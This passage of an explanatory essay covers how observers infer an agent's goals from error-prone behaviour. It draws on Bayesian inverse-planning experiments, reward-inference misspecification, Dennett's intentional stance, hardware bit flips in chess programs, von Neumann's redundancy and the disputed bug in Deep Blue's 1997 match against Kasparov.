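In a second experiment, with sixty other children, half watched a person's hands slip off the dumbbell and half watched a machine with pincers make the same movements. Afterwards, 60 percent of those who had seen the person pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10 percent of those who had seen the machine. Since the movements were the same, the children seem to have treated the person, but not the machine, as something that could have a goal. In Bayesian terms, this is a difference in what they believed before they saw any movement.

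What children see a machine do can change that belief. According to *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development in infants*, a 2024 review, 17-month-olds followed a person's gaze more often than a humanoid robot's. But toddlers may understand what a robot is referring to if it also speaks, or if they have watched it interact socially with adults.

Meltzoff left open whether the children thought of the adult as having an intention in mind or only saw the action as directed at a result. The second interpretation is enough to predict that the adult will try the button again.

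### Running a plan backwards

Researchers can compare adults' inferences about goals with an explicit calculation. Planning works out actions from a goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people infer goals by using Bayes' rule to reverse this process. They presented this as a precise version of Dennett's intentional stance.

Participants watched a dot move across a grid 17 squares wide and up to nine squares high. They were told that the dot was an intelligent alien that couldn't pass through walls. In the model, each step carries a penalty proportional to its length until the alien reaches its goal, so a perfectly rational alien takes the shortest route. The alien's choices follow the Boltzmann model, which makes short routes likely but allows for some bad steps.

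Bayes' rule still requires a list of possible goals, and the kind of goal on the list affects what counts as a mistake. Baker and colleagues gave the example of a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns round and runs the other way. She may be moving erratically towards her original destination, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand, such as posting a letter. They built a model for each explanation, and added a simple rule that inferred the goal only from the direction of the agent's latest step.

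In the first experiment, 16 people rated the likelihood of three marked goals whenever the animation paused. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien had been aiming for at an earlier point along it. In the third, 23 people saw complete journeys and predicted which route the alien would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average judgements, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

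| Model of the alien's goal | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The model with one fixed goal can explain a detour only as noise. To fit people's judgements in the first experiment, it had to treat the alien as much less reliable than the other models did, so each step counted as weaker evidence about the goal. The rule based on the latest step did nearly as well as the best model in that experiment, because most paths pointed clearly at one goal. It failed when the alien's earlier steps mattered. In some animations, the alien walked around a wall even though a gap in the wall offered the quickest way to goal B. People took this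 as evidence against B even when the latest steps were equally consistent with A and B.

An observer can explain any detour by assuming the alien planned an extra stop, just as they can explain any bad move by inventing a strange desire. Bayes' rule limits this because a more complicated goal starts with a lower probability. A small detour doesn't justify assuming an extra stop, but a large one may, particularly if the alien passes through the same square from several starting points. People's judgements followed this pattern closely in the third experiment.

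The correlations measure agreement with other people, who might all be wrong about the alien. The participants also knew from the start that they were watching an agent with a goal. The aliens' bad steps were wasteful at worst, while a chess blunder often makes the goal impossible to reach.

### An agent that plans a little at a time

In 2020, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues studied irreversible failure. In one of their puzzles, an agent walks through a maze to collect one of three coloured gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that wants the blue gem might use its only key on the first door, without noticing that there is a second door and that it should have fetched two other keys first. It can then never reach the gem. A method that assumes agents always choose achievable goals would rule out the blue gem, even though that is the agent's goal.

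Their model of the agent doesn't require it to see the whole route before it moves. It works as follows:

1. The agent draws a search budget at random, which limits how many situations it will explore. Very large budgets are unlikely, and so, with the settings the researchers used, are very small ones.
2. It searches forward from where it is. It mostly explores situations that seem cheap to reach and close to the goal, but there is some randomness in the order.
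3. When the budget runs out, it adopts the path to the last situation it explored, even if that path stops short of the goal.
4. It follows this partial plan. When the plan ends, or something happens that the plan didn't allow for, it draws a new budget and searches again.

An agent like this can take several steps in a row in the wrong direction, because all those steps belong to one short-sighted plan. It therefore represents runs of errors better than a model that gives each step a separate chance of error.

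The observer doesn't know the agent's goal, budgets or plans, and there are too many combinations to check, so the method keeps a limited set of hypotheses. Each pairs a goal with a partial plan that an agent with that goal might have made. When the real agent moves, hypotheses that predicted the move gain weight and the others lose it. If a hypothetical plan runs out, the observer extends it by simulating a little more planning. The observer can occasionally discard the hypotheses with the least weight and copy those with the most. It can also restore a discarded goal that the agent now seems to be approaching, or replace a plan from the point where it stopped matching the agent's actions. The estimated probability of a goal is the total weight of the hypotheses that share it.

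The researchers compared this method with two observers that used the Boltzmann model. One had to work out good actions throughout the puzzle, and the other had the unfair advantage of knowing in advance which paths the agents would take. The tasks were navigating the maze, delivering a passenger by taxi, spelling words with lettered blocks, and attacking computer servers in a simulation. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first after seeing three quarters of the agent's actions.

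| Task | Possible goals | Limited planning | Boltzmann | Boltzmann with paths in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Block words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary Boltzmann observer did no better than guessing on the gems and the server attacks, mainly because its calculations never finished. At this late stage, a Boltzmann observer given the paths in advance did much better than the new method on the taxi task and slightly better on all the others. The table is therefore stronger evidence for the new method's efficiency than for its account of errors. On the gems, the new method needed less than a second per step on average, while the ordinary Boltzmann observer needed 154 seconds. After only a quarter of the actions, the new method ranked the true gem first in 74 percent of cases, compared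 with 44 percent for the Boltzmann observer that had the paths.

A small comparison with people gave more support to the new account of errors. Eight people judged the agent's goal in ten versions of the gem puzzle, six of which included inefficient or failed plans. Their average judgements had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the limited-planning method and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann observer that had the paths in advance. In one version, the agent turned back to fetch a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. People switched their judgement to blue, but the Boltzmann observer still rated yellow as more likely, because its model assigns a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its own steps for no reason.

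### Wrong goals, wrong plans and wrong actions

Someone who takes one step out of the house and turns back for their keys may just have moved too soon. Someone who turns back at the bus stop probably forgot to plan for the keys at all. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory*, used this example to distinguish mistakes in carrying out a plan from mistakes in the plan itself. Their model extended the 2020 one, on which some of them had worked, to allow for three sorts of mistake:

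- A mistaken goal, as when someone who wants to spell "pear" briefly has "paer" in mind.
- A mistaken plan, which comes from limited search.
- A mistaken action, as when someone drops a block in the wrong place.

If each step towards the bus stop were an independent slip with a probability of 5 percent, the probability of ten in a row would be about one in ten trillion. Forgetting the keys once is a far more plausible explanation for all ten steps.

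The first experiment used the gem puzzle and left out mistaken goals because the goals were so simple. The researchers recruited twenty people online and analysed the answers of 18. Each watched 16 animations and, whenever the animation paused, chose the gem or gems the agent most likely wanted. The full model's correlation with their average judgements was 0.87. In one animation, the agent wanted the red gem but used a key on the first of two doors and could no longer get through the second. People recognised that it wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see that it would fail. At that moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, because yellow was the only gem the agent could still reach.

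In the second experiment, the agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. The researchers analysed data from 27 of 32 participants, who each watched ten animations, and the full model's correlation with their judgements was 0.86. When the agent stacked "paer", people guessed "pear". The Boltzmann model favoured "reap" because the agent could reach it in fewer moves.

The researchers also tested versions of the model that left out one sort of mistake, to find out which parts mattered. The full model had the highest overall correlation in both experiments, but in the gem puzzle, models that allowed only for mistaken actions did slightly better when those were the only mistakes. In the block task, simpler models did slightly better on both mistaken plans and mistaken actions. Many of the mistaken plans in that task took only one or two moves to undo, so the Boltzmann model could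 account for them as mistaken actions. The full model's advantage was that it didn't fail badly when the type of mistake changed.

People could infer the right goal without being able to say what had gone wrong. When asked about the last two animations, participants noticed 81 percent of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70 percent in the block task, but they correctly identified mistaken actions in only 20 percent of cases. An observer apparently doesn't need to diagnose each error correctly, as long as the errors don't count too heavily against the true goal.

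### What happens when the error model is wrong?

The chess example suggested that an observer can be quite wrong about how often a player errs and still identify the goal. Being wrong about the kind of error is more dangerous, as the losing capture from the earlier example shows. That capture was worth −5.0, while the alternatives were worth +1.0 and +0.8. Under the Boltzmann model with b = 2, a player who wants to win almost never makes it, and a player who wants to lose almost always does. An observer who sees the capture should therefore favour "wants to lose" by about 270,000 to 1.

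But a player who wants to win and doesn't look far enough ahead to see the danger will make the capture 82 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. An equally short-sighted player who wants to lose will make it only about 5 percent of the time, because it seems to win a pawn. If the player is short-sighted, then, the capture favours "wants to win" by about 16 to 1. An observer who thought the player was equally likely to have seen or missed the danger would learn almost nothing about the goal from the capture.

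Being wrong about the player's options carries a similar risk. An observer who overlooks a check may wonder why the player didn't take an undefended queen, when the rules didn't allow it. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies such errors in robots that infer what people want from their choices. In the most extreme case, a person's choice is the worst for their true goal among the options the robot assumes they had, so the robot becomes confident that they want the opposite. Other errors about the options do much less harm, so a designer who can't avoid errors may be able to choose a safer kind.

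*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows mathematically that one can construct a small bias in behaviour that leads an observer to an arbitrarily large error about the goal. It also identifies assumptions under which the error about the goal is at most proportional to the error in the observer's model of behaviour, so halving the model's error halves the worst possible mistake about what the person wants. This second result is reassuring only if people's real biases satisfy those assumptions, although tests with simulated and human data supported the theory.

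Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on agents that didn't fit its assumptions. After three quarters of an agent's actions, it ranked the true goal first in 73 percent of gem puzzles when the agent judged distance by the rule of thumb the observer assumed, and in 90 percent when the agent used a better rule. In the block puzzles, accuracy fell from 87 to 43 percent when the agent used a much cruder rule. The method also identified the goals of five people in 79 percent of gem puzzles and 73 percent of block puzzles. An observer who underestimates an agent may still do well, because an efficient agent's actions point more clearly to its goal. Very erratic behaviour is hard to interpret even with the right model.

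Irrationality can also be systematic. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person can reveal more about their goals than a perfectly rational one. They modelled faults such as caring too little about what happens later by changing terms in the Bellman equation. This equation defines the best plan by adding the immediate reward of each action to the value of the situation it leads to.

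A chess example shows how a fault of this kind can help. Suppose a player wants to win, and an observer wants to know whether she also enjoys games with the queens on the board. If she sees a forced checkmate, she will play it whatever she thinks of queens, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. If she is too short-sighted to see the checkmate, she may have to decide whether to exchange queens, and her decision reveals what she likes. That decision provides one bit of information if the two preferences were equally likely beforehand and she always acts on hers.

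The observer learns this only by knowing that she is short-sighted. Someone who thought she had seen the checkmate would conclude that she didn't want to win. Chan and colleagues likewise found that wrongly treating a systematically irrational person as a Boltzmann agent can harm the inference more than the irrationality itself does.

### Beliefs, attention and longer lists of goals

Research since 2025 has mostly extended these methods by inferring more than the goal. In *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025), the observer infers an agent's goal and beliefs together. The agent still follows a Boltzmann model, but it chooses the action that seems best from where it believes it is. Dennett's computer with a bishop recorded on the wrong square is a similar case, because an apparent blunder is evidence about its record of the board as well as its goal.

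Other models allow for limits on attention. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that have to give something up to get information about their situation. A chess player might lose a rook in a distant corner of the board because they didn't take the time to look there. An observer who allows for this has less reason to think the player didn't care about losing the rook.

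Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledged that their finite list of goals was a limitation, since their observer chose among at most twenty and people can want far more things than that. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) replaces the list with short computer programs, which can describe subgoals, the order in which to do things and limits on where objects may go. The method then checks how well a planner with limited rationality, working from each program, would reproduce a demonstration. This lets the observer consider goals that nobody wrote down in advance, but it also gives the observer many more ways to misinterpret a mistake as something the agent wanted.

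Models are still usually compared with human judgements. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) reports an experiment in which sixty participants saw an agent's action on a set of coloured blocks and judged which of two final arrangements it was aiming for. In other trials, they saw the arrangements before and after and judged which action the agent had taken first. The GenEA model's correlation with their judgements was 0.88, higher than that of any alternative. This is similar to the figures from 2020 and 2021, but the tasks were different, so the numbers don't show whether the models have improved.

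An observer can also choose which situations to watch. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies a method for picking those in which behaviour should reveal the most about an agent's mental limits. In chess, an observer could test how far ahead a player looks by setting up a position where taking a pawn looks safe for three moves but loses the game on the fourth. A position where short-sighted and far-sighted players would both recapture wouldn't help. If the observer doesn't know the player's goal either, the pawn trap may not be enough, because a far-sighted player who wants to lose would also take the pawn. The observer would also need a position without a trap, where only a player who wanted to lose would give away a piece.

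## What happens to the interpretation when the hardware or its surroundings fail?

A chess computer may give away a piece because it didn't look far enough ahead, because someone programmed it to lose, or because two wires have touched. In "Intentional Systems", Dennett called prediction failures of the last kind "short-circuit falsifications". In these cases, the prediction can fail even if the observer is right about the computer's goals, its information and the best move.

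Dennett held that the intentional stance can't predict such failures even in principle. He thought only the physical stance can predict a malfunction, with one exception. If designers build a device to fail after a certain time, its failure is in a sense part of its proper functioning, and someone who knows the design can predict it.

An observer who can't foresee which move will go wrong may still know how often moves go wrong. If machines of this type have failed once in ten thousand moves in the past, the observer can add that rate to the expected error rate without knowing any electronics. Rare faults therefore do little harm to prediction on average, but they do more harm to interpretation, because the observer has to decide whether an output is still a chess move and, if so, whether it reveals anything about what the machine was trying to do.

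### A stray glider in Rendell's machine

Rendell's Turing machine makes it possible to work out what debris would do to a computer in the Game of Life. The effect depends on which part a stray glider hits and when.

The gliders that record a tape symbol shuttle between two walls. Rendell explains that each wall is a stream of gliders, one every 30 ticks. When a trapped glider meets a wall glider at right angles, the collision turns the trapped glider back and removes the wall glider from the stream. In the original machine, the walls are 15 cells apart and the round trip takes 120 ticks, so the trapped glider always returns just as a new wall glider arrives.

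If a stray glider destroys a wall glider that was about to turn back a trapped glider, the trapped one may escape through the gap, and the machine will later read a different symbol from the one it wrote. In the universal machine, every combination of full and empty places stands for some symbol, so the compartment would show no sign of the error. An observer who knew the interpretation scheme would read the new symbol as confidently as the old one. A later version of the tape is less vulnerable to this because a glider needs a gap of two missing wall gliders to escape, so losing one might have no effect.

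A stray glider can also add data. If it arrives in the right lane at the right moment, it counts as a 1, because the parts further along respond only to a glider's position and timing.

Damage to the machine's table of instructions could last longer. Each instruction circulates in a loop with eight places and is copied back into the loop every 240 ticks. If a stray glider emptied one of those places, the loop would keep copying the gap, and the machine would carry out the altered instruction every time it came up. If the change affected which way the head moves, it would soon scramble the tape.

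Other collisions would destroy the machinery. Several of the machine's parts contain a "queen bee", a pattern that moves back and forth and leaves a stationary pattern called a beehive each time it turns. If the beehive is still there when the queen bee returns, the queen bee is destroyed. In the part Rendell calls a buckaroo, which turns gliders 90 degrees, an eater removes the beehive. A stray glider that wrecked the eater would therefore wreck the buckaroo too, and the interpretation scheme would soon have nothing to translate.

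### One flipped bit in four places

The same thing can happen in an ordinary chess computer. Suppose a charged particle passes through a memory chip and flips one bit. The following examples use a simple imaginary program, but real programs store similar information.

The program's evaluation table gives the value of each piece in hundredths of a pawn. A knight is worth 300, which in binary is 100101100. If the last digit flips, the value becomes 301, and the program will probably play exactly as before. If the first digit flips, the value becomes 44, and the program will give up a knight to win a single pawn. This exchange is legal and looks like poor judgement. An observer who concludes that the program wants to win but undervalues knights will predict its later exchanges well, without suspecting a fault.

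The program also stores the board, using four bits for each square. White's rook is 0100 and its queen is 0101, so one flipped bit turns a rook into a queen in the program's record. The program, playing Black, may then move its king off a diagonal that nothing is attacking. Like Dennett's computer with the misplaced bishop, it plays sensibly for the wrong position. We can predict its moves by assuming it thinks the rook is a queen. When White moves the rook, the program copies the wrong code to the new square, so the false belief persists.

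To generate moves, the program numbers the squares from 0 to 63, starting at the bottom left and going along each row. Its table of moves lists a knight's jump two squares up and one to the right as adding 17, or 10001 in binary. If the last digit flips, the number becomes 16, which is two squares straight up. The program may then move a knight from g1 to g3. The output is still readable as "knight to g3", but the move is illegal. An observer could say that the program has a false belief about how knights move, and this might help with prediction, because the program uses the same table to work out its opponent's replies. But asking which legal move is best won't predict the knight's move to g3, because that move is illegal.

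The control code determines which instruction the processor carries out next. A flipped bit there may send the processor to memory that contains no instructions, and the program stops. At first, an observer at the board can't tell whether the program has stopped or is still calculating, and may reasonably guess that the position is difficult. As the minutes pass, that guess becomes less plausible, and no other chess explanation is more plausible.

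| Place of the flipped bit | What the program does | How it looks in chess terms | Do chess terms still predict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation table, last digit | Plays as before | Normal play | Yes |
| Evaluation table, first digit | Gives a knight for a pawn | Poor judgement | Yes, once the observer allows for the wrong value |
| Stored board | Avoids threats that don't exist | A false belief | Yes, once the observer knows the wrong position |
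| Move generator | Moves a knight straight ahead | An illegal move | Only with altered rules |
| Control code | Stops | A very long think | No |

The effect of a flipped bit depends on where the bit is stored and what it does. A flip in the control code, for example, can leave the program running. On the Intel-type processors in many desktop computers, the codes for "jump if less" and "jump if greater or equal" differ by one bit. If that bit flipped where the program compares each candidate move with the best so far, the program could keep the worse of the two every time. It would then search as thoroughly as before but play the worst move it found. An observer who used Bayes' rule would soon conclude that the program wanted to lose, and would predict its moves well.

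People are likely to notice one of these faults much sooner if it causes an illegal move than if it causes a poor but legal one. Suppose that a healthy program makes a poor but legal move once in fifty moves, while a fault causes one only once in a million. When the observer sees a poor move, the odds are 20,000 to 1 that the program was working normally. The observer will usually be right to blame bad judgement, but will nearly always mistake a real fault of this kind for it. A healthy program never makes an illegal move, so even a very rare fault, or a mistake in the code, explains one better than bad judgement does.

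### How an unreliable machine follows its program

Electrical disturbances occur constantly in a computer, but they rarely change a move. Dennett gave part of the reason in 1971. Because computers are digital, he wrote, quantum indeterminacy would cancel out rather than accumulate, unless someone had built in a device to amplify it, such as a "randomizer" containing radium.

Thresholds cancel small disturbances. A common family of chips at the time sent a 1 as at least 2.4 volts and accepted anything above 2.0 volts as a 1. If a disturbance took 0.3 volts off the signal, the next chip still received a 1 and sent it on at full strength. Without thresholds, independent disturbances of about 0.3 volts each would typically add up to about 3 volts after a hundred stages, more than the signal itself.

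Thresholds remove small disturbances completely, but a disturbance that crosses one turns a 1 into a 0. To survive this, a machine needs spare copies. Suppose three circuits calculate the same bit and a fourth takes the majority. If each copy is wrong one time in a thousand, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

or about three in a million. Dennett's program applied the same rule when it gave three dots the colour of the majority. Voting works only if the copies usually get the answer right and don't all fail for the same reason. Three chips with the same mistake in their design will agree on the wrong answer.

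The circuit that counts the votes may also fail. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956). Suppose each of three inputs is wrong with probability x, and the voter reports the opposite of the majority with probability e. If all the errors are independent, the output is wrong with probability

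e + (1 − 2e)(3x² − 2x³)

If e is 1 percent and x is 10 percent, the output is wrong 3.7 percent of the time. If three such outputs go to another voter, its output is wrong 1.4 percent of the time, and after a few more rounds the rate settles just above 1 percent. Voting can stop errors from building up over a long calculation, although it can't make the output more reliable than the voter. This works only if the voter fails less than one time in six. Above that rate, repeated voting pushes the error rate towards 50 percent, where the output carries no information.

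Von Neumann then showed how to do better than a single voter. He replaced each wire with a large bundle of wires meant to carry the same signal, and counted the bundle as a 1 if nearly all of its wires carried a 1. For parts that fail once in 200 uses, he calculated that bundles of 1,000 wires would fail about 2.7 percent of the time, and bundles of 10,000 about once in six billion uses. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would have needed bundles of about 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, which was impractical in 1956.

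Von Neumann's result shows that a description of the whole machine can be far more accurate than any description of a single part. In his machine, the parts are noisy and the pure pattern exists only in what large numbers of them do together, whereas Fodor thought that the noise in human behaviour obscured a purer pattern underneath. If such a machine played chess, someone who followed its program could predict its moves almost perfectly, even though every wire was unreliable.

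Modern memory gets much of the benefit with less added hardware by using error-correcting codes. For example, a simple code can protect White's rook, stored as 0100, by adding three check bits. Each check bit forms a group with three of the digits and is set so that the group has an even number of 1s. The first group contains digits 1, 2 and 4, the second contains 1, 3 and 4, and the third contains 2, 3 and 4, so the rook's check bits are 1, 0 and 1. If the last digit flips, the rook becomes a queen, but all three groups now have an odd number of 1s. Only the fourth digit belongs to all three groups, so the memory flips it back. Each possible single flip makes a different combination of groups odd, so the memory can correct any of them. The memory in most servers uses a longer code, typically with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data, which corrects any single flipped bit and detects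 any two.

When a particle flips a bit and an error-correcting code repairs it, the program never receives the wrong value. Someone taking the physical stance would have to trace each of these steps to reach the same prediction as someone who ignored them.

### How often hardware fails, and how often it matters

Memory errors are common in large groups of computers. In *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (2009), Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber found that each year about a third of the machines they studied at Google had at least one correctable memory error, and about 1.3 percent had an error that their error-correcting codes could detect but not correct. A module that had one error was much more likely than others to have another in the same month, so many of the errors probably came from damaged chips rather than chance events such as passing particles.

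More recent studies have focused on processors that give wrong answers without warning. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild and colleagues, 2021) reports that Google found a few such cores, the separate processing units on a chip, per several thousand machines. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023), Wang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at the Chinese company Alibaba and found the problem in 3.61 of every 10,000.

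Graphics processors have silent faults too. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of work on 16,384 graphics processors, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. That is about one for every 400 years of running a single processor. The true rate may be higher, because the figure includes only faults that interrupted the work and someone traced to their cause.

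These averages are a poor guide to any one machine. Nearly all of Alibaba's processors passed the tests, but the few faulty ones could fail repeatedly. Someone betting on a chess computer's moves therefore has little reason to worry about silent faults at first. But if the same calculation has gone wrong twice on the same machine, the bettor should expect it to go wrong again.

Some real faults closely resemble the false belief about the rook. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), by Dixit and colleagues at Meta, describes a processor that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down, as 0 instead of 156. The fault came to light because a decompression program calculated a size of zero for some files and left them out. In the language of the intentional stance, the program believed that the files were empty and sensibly skipped them. This description correctly predicts the program's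 behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone find the faulty processor.

Such a machine may also pass its own checks. Hochschild and colleagues described a core that encrypted data incorrectly but reversed the mistake when it decrypted them, so the data came back intact. Decrypting them on another core would have produced gibberish. Likewise, a chess computer that checked its moves on the core that had chosen them might find nothing wrong.

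Many faults never affect the output. *A Systematic Methodology to Compute the Architectural Vulnerability Factors for a High-Performance Microprocessor* (Mukherjee et al., 2003) estimated what share of bit flips in each part of a processor would affect a program's results. In a model of an Intel processor, the share was 28 percent for the queue of waiting instructions and 9 percent for the units that carry them out. Flips nearly always matter in the register that holds the address of the next instruction. They never change the result when they occur in the part that predicts which instructions will come next, because the processor checks each prediction and at worst loses a little time.

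A fault that changes a chess program's calculation may not change its move. If the program scores its best move at +1.0 and the next best at +0.2, and a fault lowers the first score to +0.9, the program will still play the same move.

### Deep Blue's forty-fourth move

The best-known dispute about a fault in a chess computer concerns Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Deep Blue had at least two relevant faults that year. They came from the team's mistakes in a chip and in the program, not from worn or damaged parts, so the machine was running as built even when it didn't do what the team intended.

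The team discovered one of the faults during tests in February. When Deep Blue searched far ahead, it began to find a queen that wasn't there, according to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), an article in *The New York Times*. "Deep Blue was thinking there was an extra queen on the road," said Joe Hoane, one of the team. The cause was a new chip designed by his colleague Feng-hsiung Hsu, and adjusting the software took two weeks. It was natural for Hoane to describe the symptom this way, since the machine was choosing moves as if the queen existed, but the team needed the design stance to find the cause. Three copies of the chip would not have helped, because they would all have made the same error.

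The disputed move came at the end of the first game, on 3 May, when Kasparov was winning. On its forty-fourth move, Deep Blue put a rook on d1, which did nothing to stop Kasparov's pawns. He advanced one of them to the seventh row, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

Hsu gave a first-hand explanation in his book *Behind Deep Blue* (2002), which is excerpted in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, an online discussion that includes the chess programmer Robert Hyatt. Hsu wrote that a bug had made the machine play the rook to d1, which lost at once. It had "intended" to play the rook to f5, which would have prolonged the game. The same bug had occurred in a training match, when a smaller version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn for no apparent reason. Hsu connected the bug with the way the program handled its time limits, and said that Hoane fixed it that night.

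Murray Campbell, another of the designers, also described a bug when he spoke to the statistician Nate Silver for *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). In The Verge's account, *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue's historic win over chess champ Kasparov*, the machine couldn't select a move, so it chose one at random. Hsu also called the move in the training match random, but his remark about f5 suggests that Deep Blue had already found the move it should have played against Kasparov. The two designers agree that there was a bug, but the published versions differ on exactly what it did.

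Accounts disagree more about how Kasparov interpreted the move. A 2002 Slashdot review of Hsu's book says that Kasparov's team spent the whole night on it and concluded that Deep Blue had rejected the normal move because it had seen a very deep checkmate. Silver went further, arguing, as Andy Boyd of the University of Houston retells it, that Kasparov took the strange move for a sign of superior intelligence and that it badly shook his confidence. Campbell was more cautious and said only that the bug may have made Kasparov misunderstand what the machine could do.

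Kasparov denied that the bug had unnerved him. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017), a review of his book about the match, reports that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing that computers do when they are losing. He blamed the second game instead. Hyatt first called the whole story nonsense. When someone quoted Hsu's book, he accepted that there had been a bug but still thought its effect on Kasparov was speculation. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since Kasparov's team could have believed in the deep checkmate even if he didn't. Kasparov's denial is first-hand, but he made it twenty years later and has a strong interest in how people explain his defeat.

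Some versions of the story also confuse two moves. Finley, in *Wired* in 2012, linked the bug to a refined defensive move that made Kasparov and others suspect human help. TIME suggested that a move Kasparov thought too unlike a machine's may have been a random choice. But according to Hsu, the bug occurred in the first game, and the move that aroused suspicion came in the second, when Deep Blue moved a bishop to e4 instead of using its queen to attack Black's pawns.

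Deep Blue's log, which Hyatt quotes, shows an ordinary reason for the bishop move. The machine rated the queen move highest until it searched one level deeper. Its value then fell from 55 to 32, so the machine switched to the bishop move, valued at 37. Hyatt's own program, Crafty, made the same switch in under thirty seconds on later hardware. The bishop move was surprising because Deep Blue had searched further than its opponent, so an observer could explain it by the machine's goal and what its search had found.

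If Kasparov's team read the rook move as foresight, they were following Dennett's order of revision, in which one doubts the other player's rationality last. They would probably have called the move a mistake if a much weaker program had made it, but it was natural to suppose that a machine examining 200 million positions a second had information they lacked.

A night of analysis couldn't settle the matter, however, because the bug would have produced the same move whether or not the normal move, f5, led to checkmate. Finding a checkmate would show only that Deep Blue could have had a reason to avoid f5. A better test would have been to give the machine the same position several times with different amounts of time on the clock. A deep checkmate should make it reject f5 whenever it has long enough to search, while a bug in how it handles time limits might appear only under certain settings.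 The machine's log would have been better evidence still, but Kasparov didn't have it.

An odd move is weak evidence of a fault by itself. After the match, Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederick Friedel, told *The New York Times* that another program, Fritz, had reproduced 80 percent of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so. It found most of the others after six or eight hours, but never found about 1 percent of them. Some unusual moves are excellent, so an opponent can't tell a fault from a deep idea just because other programs would have played something else.

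Kasparov's most damaging misjudgement may have had nothing to do with the bug. UALR Public Radio (2014), in a programme that includes Campbell's recollections, put the turning point in the second game, which Kasparov resigned. He learned only the next day that he could have drawn it by checking the king endlessly. Collins reports that Kasparov wasn't looking for opportunities that he thought a computer would have spotted. If so, he lost half a point by assuming that Deep Blue was more rational than it was, and nobody has shown that it malfunctioned that day.

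## Who decides which behaviour is the error?

Deep Blue's designers could call its forty-fourth move an error because they knew what they had meant the program to do, while Kasparov's team could judge only from the moves. People who interpret other people are usually in the team's position, since nobody has a specification of a person to check the behaviour against. They have to decide which actions show what someone wants and which are mistakes. Two careful observers may decide differently, and Dennett thought that sometimes nothing could show either of them to be wrong.

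### Two readings of Ella

In "Real Patterns", Dennett brings back the bettors Jones and Brown and has them predict the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Each man interprets her by attributing beliefs and desires to her, such as the belief that she should bring her queen out early. Their interpretations broadly agree but differ on some points, so the men sometimes bet differently.

Suppose Brown and Jones each make 100 predictions. They agree and are right 85 times, and they agree and are wrong 5 times. In the other 10 cases they disagree, and each man is right in five. Both have been right 90 times, and both had allowed for about ten misses. Each man treats the five disagreements he got wrong as noise.

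If there were a pattern in who wins, either man could use it to improve. For example, if Brown won every disagreement about money and lost all the others, someone who knew this could be right 95 times. Dennett's argument works only if there is no such pattern and knowing both interpretations is no better than knowing one.

The men may still disagree about something as momentous as whether Ella will kill herself. Dennett imagines that Brown predicts she will and Jones predicts she won't. If she does, Brown seems to have understood her better. But Dennett argues that Jones is as entitled to call his error noise as Brown was when he was wrong about whether Ella would order steak or lobster. In her last moments the evidence would come to favour Brown's prediction, and someone who had studied her in enough detail might have foreseen her suicide earlier. Dennett replies that this would have required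 the design stance or the physical stance, and both men had accepted some errors to avoid that work.

Anyone responsible for Ella's safety would have a strong reason to use Brown's interpretation, because failing to foresee a suicide is far worse than getting a dinner order wrong. Dennett allowed for such practical reasons but denied that they show which beliefs and desires Ella really had.

Dennett didn't think that every interpretation was as good as any other. Someone could insist that Ella didn't know the gun was loaded because she took the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and then explain that mistake by some fantasy of hers. Each addition needs another to support it, and the interpretation soon becomes too long to be worth using. Dennett also accepted that one of two rival interpretations will often do better in the end. He claimed that this need not always happen, but gave no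 real example of two that remained equally good. His claim also depends on Fodor being wrong that beliefs are formulae written in the brain. If Fodor were right, the formulae in Ella's brain would determine which of the two men had described her beliefs correctly.

Davidson had already said that two interpretations of a person could be equally good, but he compared them to temperature scales. Air can be described as 32 degrees Fahrenheit or 0 degrees Celsius, and this doesn't make temperature any less real. Dennett called the analogy flawed. A formula converts Fahrenheit into Celsius, so two people with different thermometers will never disagree about whether a pond will freeze. Brown and Jones bet against each other, and their interpretations can't be converted in this way. Davidson's comparison suggests one pattern in two notations, whereas Dennett thought the same behaviour could contain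 two conflicting patterns, both real.

### One device, two lists of errors

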